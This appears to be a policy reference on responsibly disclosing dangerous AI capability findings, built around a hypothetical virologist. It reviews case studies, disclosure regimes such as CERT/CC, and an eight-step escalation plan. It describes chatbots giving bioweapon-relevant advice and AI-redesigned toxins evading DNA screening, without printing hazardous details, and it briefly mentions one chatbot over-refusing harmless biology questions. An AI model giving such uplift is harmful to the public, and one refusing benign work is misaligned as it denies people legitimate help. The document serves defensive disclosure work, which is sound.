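In 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported a supposedly new botulinum toxin, type H, but withheld the genetic sequence needed to check their claim. They had found the toxin while investigating a case of botulism in a baby. It appeared to be the first new type in more than 40 years, and the antitoxin they tried did not stop it. According to CIDRAP, they consulted several federal agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), before deciding to withhold the sequence.

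The CDC could test the claim using the antitoxin in the national stockpile, but it waited two years to receive the bacteria, according to Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). The stockpiled antitoxin fully protected mice, and tests on nerve cells supported that result. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and the part that antibodies recognise was close enough to type A for existing treatments to work. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC team, guessed that the Californians had used an older military antitoxin that had become less potent.

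A second laboratory with a different antitoxin could have caught the error early. Instead, for more than a year, anyone planning for a biological attack had reason to think the national stockpile was useless against this toxin. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the first report, once they knew of the CDC's early results.

Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, reviewed the episode in 2015. He praised the Californians for spotting the risk and the journal for publishing a warning without the sequence. He objected to keeping the sequence from other researchers, who had to work it out again themselves. He thought the Californians could have shared it under confidential agreements, through a third party with no stake in the research, or with a deadline for releasing it. He also thought other laboratories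 could have received the bacteria sooner, perhaps even before the first papers appeared.

The California department replied that it seldom identified agents that mattered to national security, had seen no immediate threat and had chosen to be careful. If the toxin really had resisted treatment, keeping its sequence out of a public database would now look wise. But the case for sending the bacteria to the CDC would have been even stronger, because someone would have needed to develop a new antitoxin.

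The virologist could make the same mistake by announcing that a chatbot gives expert help with a dangerous virus and refusing to show anyone her evidence. Her two reviewers reduce that risk if they test the claim themselves instead of just reading her summary.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and few natural predators could digest it, so it could spread through people, animals, crops and the wild. The scientists estimated that someone could build one within 10 to 30 years. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards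 it.

The group published a commentary in *Science* and a 299-page technical report, as Zimmer (2024) reported in The New York Times. The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* explains why they went public. It acknowledges that publishing would draw attention to a destructive possibility and that publicity isn't always the best response to a threat. But well-meaning scientists were already heading towards mirror life with support from funders, and privately warning a few of them would not have stopped the rest. Malicious or reckless people would need a large budget, many skilled colleagues and years of work. The warning would therefore help the well-meaning scientists immediately and give an attacker very little to use in the near term.

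The main claim of the 2024 warning about mirror life was decades old. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* at a National Academies workshop, pointed to a 1992 letter in *Science* warning that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and to a similar warning in WIRED in 2010. Neither stopped anybody from working towards mirror life. The 2024 warning got a response because it included a detailed case that other specialists could examine, and because respected scientists, including two Nobel laureates, had put their names to it.

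In 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found that preventing it was proving harder than that agreement suggests. One difficulty is deciding where research should stop, because mirror-image molecules could be useful as medicines. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* notes that governments had not yet set out any policy, and in November 2026 Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* was still explaining the basic facts to officials.

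The mirror-life argument for full publication applies poorly to the virologist's finding. Like the mirror-life scientists, she has a warning that many well-meaning people need, since other developers may be about to release similar models. But an attacker who read about her chatbot could open an account that afternoon. The argument would suit a researcher who predicted that models due in several years would have a dangerous ability, because developers would have time to prepare and attackers would not yet have a model to use.

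### The toxin-screening study

The study of AI-designed toxins gives finders the most complete example to follow of these cases. Before publishing, the researchers told the people who could fix the problem, waited for the fix, and set up a way to share the sensitive details.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, started the study on a hunch. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order against known dangerous sequences. While preparing for a workshop in October 2023, Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign ricin thousands of times. The tools changed the protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its shape, which its effect depends on. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that nearly all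 the new versions passed the screening at four companies.

The researchers then widened the circle in stages, as Horvitz, Wittmann and two of their co-authors described on a podcast from Microsoft Research:

- **October 2023.** They approached the heads of two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and quietly showed a paper to a few trusted contacts. An official at the White House science office called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.
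- **One to two weeks later.** All the major screening platforms had a first patch.
- **Until mid-2024.** A small confidential group, including makers of screening software, extended the tests from ricin to 72 proteins and improved the patches.
- **About July 2024.** They told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members include more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, about the flaw and where to get the updated software.
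- **December 2024.** They released a cautious preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (2024).
- **October 2025.** *Science* published the full study.

Jake Beal, who worked on the screening software at the defence contractor RTX, asked early on whom the group could safely tell. They decided they could tell anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Beal saw no point in withholding the findings from people who could so easily reproduce them.

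To measure the patches, the group used a computer to score each redesigned protein on how realistic it looked and how closely its predicted shape matched the original. Proteins that scored well on both were the most likely to work as toxins. Before the patches, some tools flagged hardly any of these. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's summary of the study, describes the improvement afterwards as great. The patched tools caught about 97% of the likeliest variants on average, so about 3% still got through. These figures rest on predictions, because the group did not make the proteins and test whether they were toxic.

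Wittmann said that the group wrote its first paper within a month, then spent 18 months to two years deciding what to release. Some advisers wanted everything published so that other people could build defences, while others wanted nothing published. The group submitted a version without the most sensitive details, and the journal's reviewers asked it to restore some of them.

The solution was tiered access, which means publishing a summary openly and giving sensitive details only to vetted people. Anyone can read the paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the rest in three tiers, from least to most sensitive:

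1. the redesigned protein sequences
2. the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught
3. the computer code that produced them.

Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said the authors had asked how much easier each item would make an attacker's work, compared with setting up the publicly available tools from scratch. The second tier is a good example of evidence that looks harmless. A scientist needs a list of passes and failures to check the study, but an attacker could also use it to see which sequences to order.

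A researcher who wants the data tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. According to Alexanian, the scheme is based on the assumption that most people with a good reason should get access. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them. Horvitz (2025), in *When AI Meets Biology*, adds that the rules allow for releasing material once the risk has passed and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

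The NSABB had recommended something similar for the H5N1 papers, but nobody had built it. The authors arranged the storage, reviewers and funding before the paper appeared, and *Science* accepted the plan. They also released more than they had first intended. Alexanian said that scientists who had read earlier, vaguer warnings about AI and biology found this paper much more convincing because it contained data.

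The model has limits. A patch works only at companies that screen their orders, and Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) concedes that most screening is still voluntary and uneven. The software also compares new proteins with known ones, so a toxin unlike anything in nature could still pass. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another author, wants someone to repeat the test every six months because the design tools keep improving. Most accounts of how well the process went come from people who ran it.

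The virologist can still learn from the study's example. The makers of the screening platforms had a patch within a fortnight, without any publicity, because they wanted to fix the problem the researchers had shown them. Publicity is more useful against a company that doesn't want to act. But she can't spend two years deciding what to say while her chatbot stays on sale. Diggans told a National Academies workshop that the field needed more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard, and such norms would have saved his own group much of that time.

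She should also be wary of ranking products. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that disclosures about screening should leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which companies might let an order through. Ranking chatbots by how readily they help with viruses would similarly help an attacker find the one with the weakest safeguards.

### The transcripts in The New York Times

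In April 2026 The New York Times reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that Kevin Esvelt and other scientists had shared with its reporters. The article named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and described the subjects of several answers, including livestock diseases, a new toxin and the spread of biological material over a city. It quoted a few short phrases and described in general terms how Esvelt had approached the chatbots.

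The newspaper withheld the transcripts and, at Relman's request, the name of the pathogen he had asked about. Esvelt kept some conversations back entirely because he thought them too dangerous to share. He and others told the reporters that they worried about giving attackers a road map, but hoped that public scrutiny would make companies improve their products. Esvelt had consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, so he already had contacts at two of the three developers, though the article does not make clear what he had reported to them beforehand.

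All three companies said the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that Esvelt's Gemini transcripts came from an older model and that its own biologists had judged the information in them public and harmless. OpenAI said its example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do damage. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act, and said Claude already refused some harmless biology questions as a precaution.

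The companies have an interest in those answers, and the newspaper disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, so the best evidence comes from the seven outside experts in virology and biosecurity who read the transcripts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed ways of spreading an infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack, since experienced people often struggle more with turning a virus into a weapon than with making it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus from a chatbot's instructions, but he too was worried about experts using these tools.

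Showing the evidence to seven specialists instead of printing it was a sensible way to check the claim, and the California researchers would have benefited from something similar in 2013. The article's weakest part is its descriptions of particular ideas for an attack. If Kuhn is right that skilled attackers need help with logistics, even a sentence about which approach a chatbot suggested gives something away. The reporters could have described those ideas more vaguely with little loss to the story.

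The article mentions two product changes, but both came before publication, so it can't have caused them. Google said its newest models no longer answered the more serious questions, including one to which an earlier version had replied with 8,000 words on making a virus that once caused a pandemic. Anthropic had changed Claude's filters for one agricultural microbe. Google may have acted because it knew reporters were asking, or it may simply have released a better model. The article also cites a report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing dangerous biology questions. The case therefore offers little support for the idea that publicity makes companies act, although it did get all three companies to defend their products in public.

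### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The developers have their own guidelines for deciding what to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests sets out three tiers, based on discussions among experts and the industry body's member companies:

- **Tier 1** is for everyone. It includes the research question, the general method, the main results and the study's limitations.
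- **Tier 2** is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers. It includes detailed results and full descriptions of how an attack might happen.
- **Tier 3** is for those directly responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a national security agency. It includes the specific weaknesses of a particular model.

The Forum wrote these tiers for organised tests, but the virologist can apply them to her own finding. Suppose she has asked the chatbot 40 practical questions in plain language, and her reviewers judge 31 of the answers correct. A doctoral student with only a search engine answers 14 correctly. Most of the gap comes from questions about one stage of the laboratory work.

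| Layer | What she has | Tier | Who should get it before a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | "A widely used chatbot gives expert-level help with practical biology." | 1 | Anyone, but without the chatbot's name |
| Evidence, in outline | 31 out of 40 against 14, who checked the answers, and the lack of any test on beginners at the bench | 1 | Anyone |
| Evidence, in detail | The scores for each stage, and what an attacker might do with that help | 2 | Government scientists, other developers, vetted researchers |
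| Method | The exact questions and their order | 3 | The developer and an agency's technical staff |
| Output | The chatbot's answers | 3, as the closest fit | Only a recipient who needs them and can't safely produce them |

The Forum has no separate category for the output. It says that test questions containing hazardous information belong in Tier 2 or 3, and a correct answer is at least as hazardous as the question.

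The headline in the table uses "biology" rather than "virology" because the Forum allows testers to withhold the exact field if naming it would draw attention to a threat. Withholding the field matters more for her than for most testers, because her ordinary questions are easy to guess. It also makes the warning vaguer, so some readers will dismiss it. The outline scores help because they show that she has measured something without revealing what to ask.

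The Forum's brief gives contradictory advice on naming the virologist's chatbot, which is already public and has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The Forum recommends identifying a model the public can already use, so that outside experts can help deal with the problem, but advises against publishing the name of a model with that kind of weakness.

If the model is hosted, she should withhold its name at first. The developer can act without a public announcement, and most users can do nothing with the name except try the questions themselves. The case for naming the model is stronger once the developer has fixed the problem, because customers can then ask how long the fix took and attackers gain much less. It is also stronger if the developer has refused to act, though the name could then point attackers to a model that still gives dangerous answers.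 If the model is open-weight, she can immediately give its name in private to the companies that host copies.

The Forum would allow wider sharing of a specific weakness after a patch or a set period, such as 12 months. For a method that works on plain questions, waiting for a patch is much better than waiting a set period, because a year may pass without a fix.

Some of the experts the Forum consulted for the brief argued that a company claiming its model lacks a dangerous ability should publish more about its tests than usual, since there is supposedly less to hide. If the developer has advertised its chatbot as safe, she could ask it to release its tests instead of publishing her own.

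The tiers leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. The Forum calls them preliminary, notes disagreements among its experts, and marks about half of the categories as depending on the results. Its members would decide how much to reveal about their own products, and a company could use the exceptions to keep an embarrassing result private. Tier 2 also depends on trusted networks. The virologist is an outsider who doesn't belong to one, so the scientists who could best use her detailed evidence may have no reason to open her email.

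## A coordinator between finders, developers and governments

A coordinator could solve the virologist's problem of writing to strangers who have no reason to open her email. If five companies' chatbots give the same answers, the coordinator can contact all five, and it already knows most of them. If a developer sends only an automated reply, the coordinator can try people she has never heard of, and warn others if nobody responds. If she trusts neither the company nor her own government, she would prefer to give the finding to a body that sells no chatbot and has no use for an undisclosed weakness.

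### How software security does it

Software security has had such a coordinator since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. If an engineer finds a flaw in a home router and the manufacturer ignores her emails, she can report it through a form on CERT/CC's website. Staff check the report and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they are short of time.

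If the coordinators accept a case, they contact the manufacturer and set an embargo, usually 45 days from their first attempt to make contact. If the manufacturer replies, they help it develop and test a patch, and they warn other companies that use the same code. If it doesn't reply, they try to warn those companies anyway, send the manufacturer a reminder, and then publish. The manufacturer and the engineer normally see a draft of the publication a week or two beforehand.

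The engineer gives up much less than she would by signing a developer's non-disclosure agreement. CERT/CC decides what appears on its own site, but she can still publish her finding at any time. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff also withhold her name from the manufacturer if she asks.

Google's Project Zero team finds flaws in other companies' software and reports them directly to the vendor (Google Project Zero, 2019). It sets its own deadlines, which are longer than CERT/CC's but less flexible.

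| Situation | CERT/CC publishes | Project Zero publishes |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor fixes the flaw in time | After 45 days, or on an agreed date | 30 days after the fix |
| There is no fix by the deadline | After 45 days anyway | After 90 days, or by day 120 if the vendor commits to shipping a fix within 14 days of the deadline and does so |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Sooner, case by case | After 7 days |
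| The fix needs deep changes, for example to a technical standard | Later, case by case | On the usual deadline, with rare exceptions |

Before setting deadlines, Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under Project Zero's deadlines, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, according to its figures to July 2025. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years of reports about the same product, though vendors may have become faster for other reasons too.

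CERT/CC defends publishing unfixed flaws on the grounds that researchers who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act. Project Zero adds that an attack usually needs several flaws in a chain, and its reports normally reveal only one. Anyone able to supply the rest could probably have managed without the report. Project Zero's argument doesn't apply to the virologist's finding, because her plain questions are enough on their own.

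Since July 2025 Project Zero has also been testing an earlier announcement. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that this alerts companies that use the vendor's code in their own products and must pass the fix on to users. Attackers learn little, since they already know that complex software has flaws. They would learn more from an announcement that somebody had just reported a particular chatbot for helping with viruses.

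The two organisations disagree about whom to tell during an embargo. CERT/CC shares details with trusted people who can help with the solution, often including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected. Project Zero refuses to do this by default, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. A coordinator for chatbots would have to share more widely than Project Zero, since several rival companies may need the same report.

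### A proposal for dangerous capabilities

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted the software model to AI after interviewing 66 experts. They wanted Congress to create a coordinating office inside the US government, which would handle a report as follows:

1. **Reporting.** Developers of the most advanced models would have to report dangerous capabilities. Contracted testers, government testers and independent researchers could also report, using a standard online form.
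2. **Sorting.** Staff would check what kind of capability it was and how urgently somebody should act. Reports from known experts could carry an electronic signature that moved them up the queue.
3. **Passing on.** The office would send the report to a standing working group for that kind of risk, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control. One agency would lead each group, and companies and outside specialists could join.
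4. **Acting.** The group would verify the capability and plan a response. A threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council.

O'Brien and colleagues would sort findings using a system borrowed from CISA, which places each software flaw in a category named after the response it needs, from "Track" to "Attend" to "Act". That would suit a busy official better than a severity score, because each category is an instruction. People would still have to agree on what terms such as "high" impact mean, since one reader might take it to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

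In one of the paper's two invented examples, academics test a new biological design tool before its release and find that it is much better than earlier versions at designing viruses. They tell the developer, which has to tell the coordinator. If the developer doesn't, the academics can do so themselves. A working group led by the Defense Department or the health department then confirms the result in a military laboratory. Over the following months, agencies ask the developer to restrict access to the tool, and DNA companies develop better ways to screen orders. Vaccine researchers may also use the tool in their own work.

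The virologist's case is harder because her chatbot is already on sale. O'Brien and colleagues write that the system works only if attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get access to a model that has it. In both of their examples, somebody discovers the capability before release, so attackers have no access yet. Attackers can already get access to her chatbot, so the system works only if they don't know about the capability.

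*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) estimates that the office would have cost only $8 million a year, with 15 staff handling between 100 and 1,000 reports. That averages about 7 to 67 reports per employee, which is manageable if most come from five to ten companies that have already tested their own models. A few hundred chat logs from concerned members of the public would take much longer to check.

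### What became of the proposal

By December 2026 no federal office was doing this job. The plan would have built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report some test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn that requirement, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which was to receive money for testing models, became CAISI later that year. CISA, which could also have housed the office, has since shrunk.

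Kraprayoon and colleagues preferred to put the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, because it already received the reports and knew the industry. That choice looks worse since export controls took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, because a company is unlikely to volunteer bad news to the agency that can impose such controls. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that the AI Safety Institute would worry companies less, since its parent agency isn't a regulator. The institute, now CAISI, still has that advantage, but it has no duty to pass on what an outsider sends it. The new federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, accepts only reports of software flaws.

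Under the 2024 memo's fallback proposal, an independent organisation such as the Software Engineering Institute could act as coordinator if the government did nothing. The institute has since taken on part of that role.

### What exists in 2026

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a central body to pass reports about AI flaws to everyone affected. A year later, *FLARE-AI* examined 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, so someone reporting a flaw that affected several companies had to describe it repeatedly.

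Their tool needs only six answers, which it turns into a standard report. The finder can download the report or send it to developers, coordinators and public databases of AI incidents. If she sends it to CERT/CC, it enters the centre's VINCE system. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff at the centre and in the institute's AI security team review the report and contact the affected companies if it warrants action.

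Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the tool was a demonstration at its launch on 1 July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations. It selects likely recipients in advance, and these can include incident databases, which exist to make problems public. The virologist should untick those and leave her questions and the chatbot's answers out of the report. The form's opening questions screen out child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit, but there is no similar check for weapons.

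The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement can reach the major developers directly. In 2024 it was unclear whether the Forum would give its members a place to share test results, because companies feared losing trade secrets and breaking competition law. The Forum has since arranged the agreement, which lets members share data on bypasses and ways to block them. There are no public figures on how much they share. Outsiders can't submit findings under the agreement, and companies that aren't members may never hear about the findings that are shared. If the virologist reports to a member, she can ask it to pass the finding on.

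Biology has one working coordinator, the SBRC, a consortium founded in 2024 that deals with DNA orders rather than chatbots. It maintains a shared definition of the genetic sequences that screening software should flag. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that flaws in this software tend to affect many products at once, whereas a typical software bug is a mistake in one company's code. Screening tools rely on the same public databases, with the same inconsistencies, and on the same understanding of biology, so when scientists learn that a supposedly harmless sequence can be dangerous, every tool may need to change.

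The usual advice to tell the vendor first is hard to follow when there may be a dozen vendors. The consortium's members have already responded together to Microsoft's study of AI-designed toxins and to a study of toxins split into parts. The members have agreements for sharing sensitive data, modelled on those in cybersecurity, and are setting up a permanent group to connect people who test the tools with people who maintain them.

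Chatbots probably resemble screening tools in this respect. Rival models learn from much the same scientific literature, so a model that gives expert help with a virus is unlikely to be the only one for long. But the consortium has an easier task. Its members want to catch dangerous orders and can add a sequence to a list, while a chatbot company has to decide which useful biology answers to stop giving.

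### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an organisation that would handle bypasses the way CERT/CC handles software flaws. It would accept reports all year from senders whose identity it had checked. It would grade the reports against a rubric that all the leading developers helped write, and outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were dangerous. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers could also use it to share data for training their filters.

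Once the embargo ended, the finder could publish with the organisation's help and collect a reward funded by the developers. The organisation would publish how many bypasses it had received, how serious they were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

A coordinator would correct much of what is wrong with the private bounties. A company could no longer grade reports about its own product in secret, or use an agreement with one finder to hide a weakness from rivals whose models have it too.

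Some details of the clearinghouse need more work. Identity checks would keep out attackers who wanted an expert to confirm that their method worked, but they would also turn away a finder who feared her own government. The clearinghouse could let a trusted university or non-profit submit on her behalf. If developers pay for the rewards, they should pay into a common fund in advance, so that a high grade doesn't cost the affected company extra. A public table of repair times could show attackers which chatbot stays vulnerable longest. Publishing the figures a year late would give attackers less to use and still embarrass a slow company.

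The design would also leave out the virologist unless it covered capabilities as well as bypasses. The proposal by O'Brien and colleagues covered capabilities but relied on a government that later changed its position. A coordinator with that proposal's scope and the independence of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's would suit her better than either proposal alone.

### How the PHP embargo failed

In October 2026, an embargo on two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, broke down. A security audit had found one of them in 2024. PHP's security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on how to fix it, since each option risked causing new problems. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work on it stopped and restarted for months. Constantin (2026) reports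 in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, later called this a structural failure and asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security.

In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to help build working attacks, and told the foundation (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). This time the developers prepared patches for a coordinated release, but the news leaked a day early (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). A forum user who accidentally broke the embargo had not known about the restrictions (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*).

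The foundation also accused Chainguard, a software security company, of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks had justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports didn't hold up and that shipping early was the wrong decision.

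Other evidence suggests that secrecy was already failing. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dated the first attempts to 17 October and reported that mass activity began soon after the release on 21 October. That day, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Whittaker concluded that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. By December, however, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

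PHP's users were lucky that the patches were almost ready when the news leaked. If the virologist's finding leaked in its first week, the developer might still be months from having a filter ready. The accidental PHP leak shows that an embargo binds only those who know about it. Anyone who sends a message about her finding should therefore state what the recipient may share and when the embargo ends.

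The dispute with Chainguard is likely to recur among chatbot companies. A supplier that ships a fix early protects its own customers, but the fix can show attackers where to look on everyone else's systems. Similarly, if one chatbot suddenly refused every question about a particular virus, curious users might ask rival chatbots the same questions. If every company waited for the slowest, all their products would stay exposed in the meantime. A coordinator could ask each developer to block a wider range of questions at first. This would hide the exact subject but inconvenience more biologists.

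Embargoes also become less reliable as more people join them. If each recipient had a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking a secret, five recipients would give about a 10% chance of a leak and twenty would give about 33%. This growing risk explains why Project Zero prefers to tell only the vendor. But leaks did not cause the long delay before the PHP embargo. A deadline in 2024 would have forced the security team to choose a repair, or at least to tell somebody that it couldn't.

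### A target for thieves

A central store of dangerous findings would be a target for theft. *FLARE-AI* warns of this risk, and its tool keeps no central copy of reports for that reason. A clearinghouse that grades findings and follows up on them must keep records, but it can limit what they contain. O'Brien and colleagues propose a coordinator that collects only the information it needs to send each report to the right place.

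For the virologist's finding, the clearinghouse would keep only the main claim, an outline of the evidence and the names of the people to contact. She could send the method straight to the developer. A specialist grading the finding could read it on a computer with no internet connection, and the clearinghouse would not need to store the chatbot's answers. A thief could still learn which companies had unresolved problems, so even this short record would need strong protection.

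### Companies that can't or won't cooperate

Competition law restricts agreements between rival companies, and uncertainty about how it applies has discouraged developers from sharing test results. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest that Congress protect safety-related sharing by law, or that the Federal Trade Commission promise in writing not to act against it. A coordinator may also reduce the problem, because it can send each company a report on its own model without the rivals having to meet. The legal risk would probably rise if companies used the coordinator to agree on which products to sell or when to release them, so its rules should forbid such discussions.

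A developer can also ignore the coordinator. CERT/CC can publish when a developer doesn't respond, but publishing the virologist's method would harm the public far more than the company. A vaguer announcement like Project Zero's might work if the coordinator handled many kinds of report. The coordinator could announce that a named developer had left a serious report unanswered for 30 days, without mentioning biology or identifying the model. Customers and journalists could then ask questions, while attackers would learn very little. The coordinator could also privately give more detail to governments and the companies that host the model.

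This pressure would work best on companies that care about their reputation in the countries where the coordinator operates. It would have little effect on a developer that had released an open-weight model and stopped supporting it, or on one whose government had told it not to reply.

### Judging biology without a patch

CERT/CC's staff know software, and few people can judge both a virology protocol and a language model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would bring in outside specialists, who would need contracts, secure computers and probably security clearances before the first urgent report arrived, because these take time to arrange. The specialists would also disagree, so the clearinghouse could record the range of opinions and act on the more serious ones until somebody had properly tested the model's answers, though this would sometimes restrict a harmless model.

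An embargo on a software flaw normally ends when users can install a patch, but an embargo on a capability finding may have no such endpoint. CERT/CC's policy shortens the wait before disclosure for especially serious threats and lengthens it for those that need deep changes. An open-weight model that helped novices make a dangerous virus would be very serious and also impossible to patch, so one rule would call for a shorter embargo and the other for a longer one.

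The coordinator would therefore have to set separate dates for telling more defenders and for telling the public. It could tell DNA companies and vaccine researchers within days, even if nobody could repair the model. It could give the public a general warning once the most urgent defences were in place. It might have to keep the method private for years, but it should review that decision on fixed dates, since other laboratories may discover the method or newer models may make it common knowledge.

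## An escalation path, tried on six cases

The virologist needs to know what to do today, whom to try if nobody answers by Monday, and when she may speak publicly. The eight steps below are this reference's proposal for someone in her position. They borrow from software security, the reviews of dual-use research and the toxin-screening study, but no company or government has adopted them. Day 0 is the day she first got convincing answers.

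### The eight steps

1. **Stop testing on day 0.** She stops once she has three or four answers that she would accept from a competent colleague. More answers would create more hazardous text without changing anyone's decision. She must not try the instructions in a laboratory, because proving a capability can itself be a crime. O’Brien and colleagues give the example of making a controlled drug to show that a model's design for it works.

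2. **Secure the records within 24 hours.** She saves the conversation on an encrypted drive and leaves the original in her account, so that the developer can find it in its logs. She also notes the time, the exact version of the model, her country, and whether she used the company's website or another product. Developers told the team behind *FLARE-AI* that they need these details to fix a problem, though most forms ask only for the model's name. She moves on when she has a one-page summary that makes sense without the answers.

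3. **Get a second judgment by day 3.** She asks two reviewers, one who knows the biology and one who knows the models. A single confirmation is enough for a private report, because a false alarm costs the developer only a few hours. If nobody has replied by day 3, she reports anyway and says that nobody has checked her work. If both reviewers think the answers harmless, she sends the developer ordinary feedback and stops.

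4. **Score the severity on the same day.** She applies Anthropic's four criteria, adds the worst plausible outcome, and chooses one of three bands. A finding is minor if other tools give the same help, and ordinary feedback is enough. It is serious if the model adds real help towards mass harm. A serious finding becomes urgent if somebody seems to be using the capability, if the method is already public, or if the developer is about to release the model's weights (its parameters). If the reviewers disagree, she uses the higher band.

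5. **Tell the developer by day 3.** Her first message contains the headline claim, an outline of the evidence and a request for a secure channel. It also says how sensitive the information is and whether she has published any of it. People who handle reports told the FLARE-AI team that they need to know about publication to set priorities, but only two of the 12 reporting systems the team studied ask. She sends the method when a person replies, then allows seven days for a temporary block or a reasoned objection.

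6. **Tell a technical government body or a coordinator two working days later.** She does this even if the developer has replied, and lets each recipient know about the other. By then the developer has had time to check its logs, and an official can chase a company that hasn't.

7. **Warn people who can build defences by day 14.** She does this once somebody else has confirmed the finding, unless a lasting fix is already in place. Defences take a long time to build. The SBRC, the DNA-screening consortium, can alert its members, and a health agency can alert vaccine researchers.

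8. **Publish the safe layers after a fix, or on day 30 without one.** Before a fix she leaves out the model's name. A developer that is close to finishing can ask for one extension of 14 days. The limit stops a company from delaying the warning indefinitely by never finishing its repair.

Better scales may eventually replace the three bands. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a shared rating system for bypasses, covering capability gain, scope and ease of use, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The White House also has a framework for evaluating advanced models, but finders can't apply it because the White House is not releasing it publicly, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*.

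The table shows the latest dates for a serious finding about a hosted model.

| Recipient | Headline claim | Evidence | Method | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | Day 1 | When they agree to help | Only if they must repeat the result | A few answers, shown on her screen |
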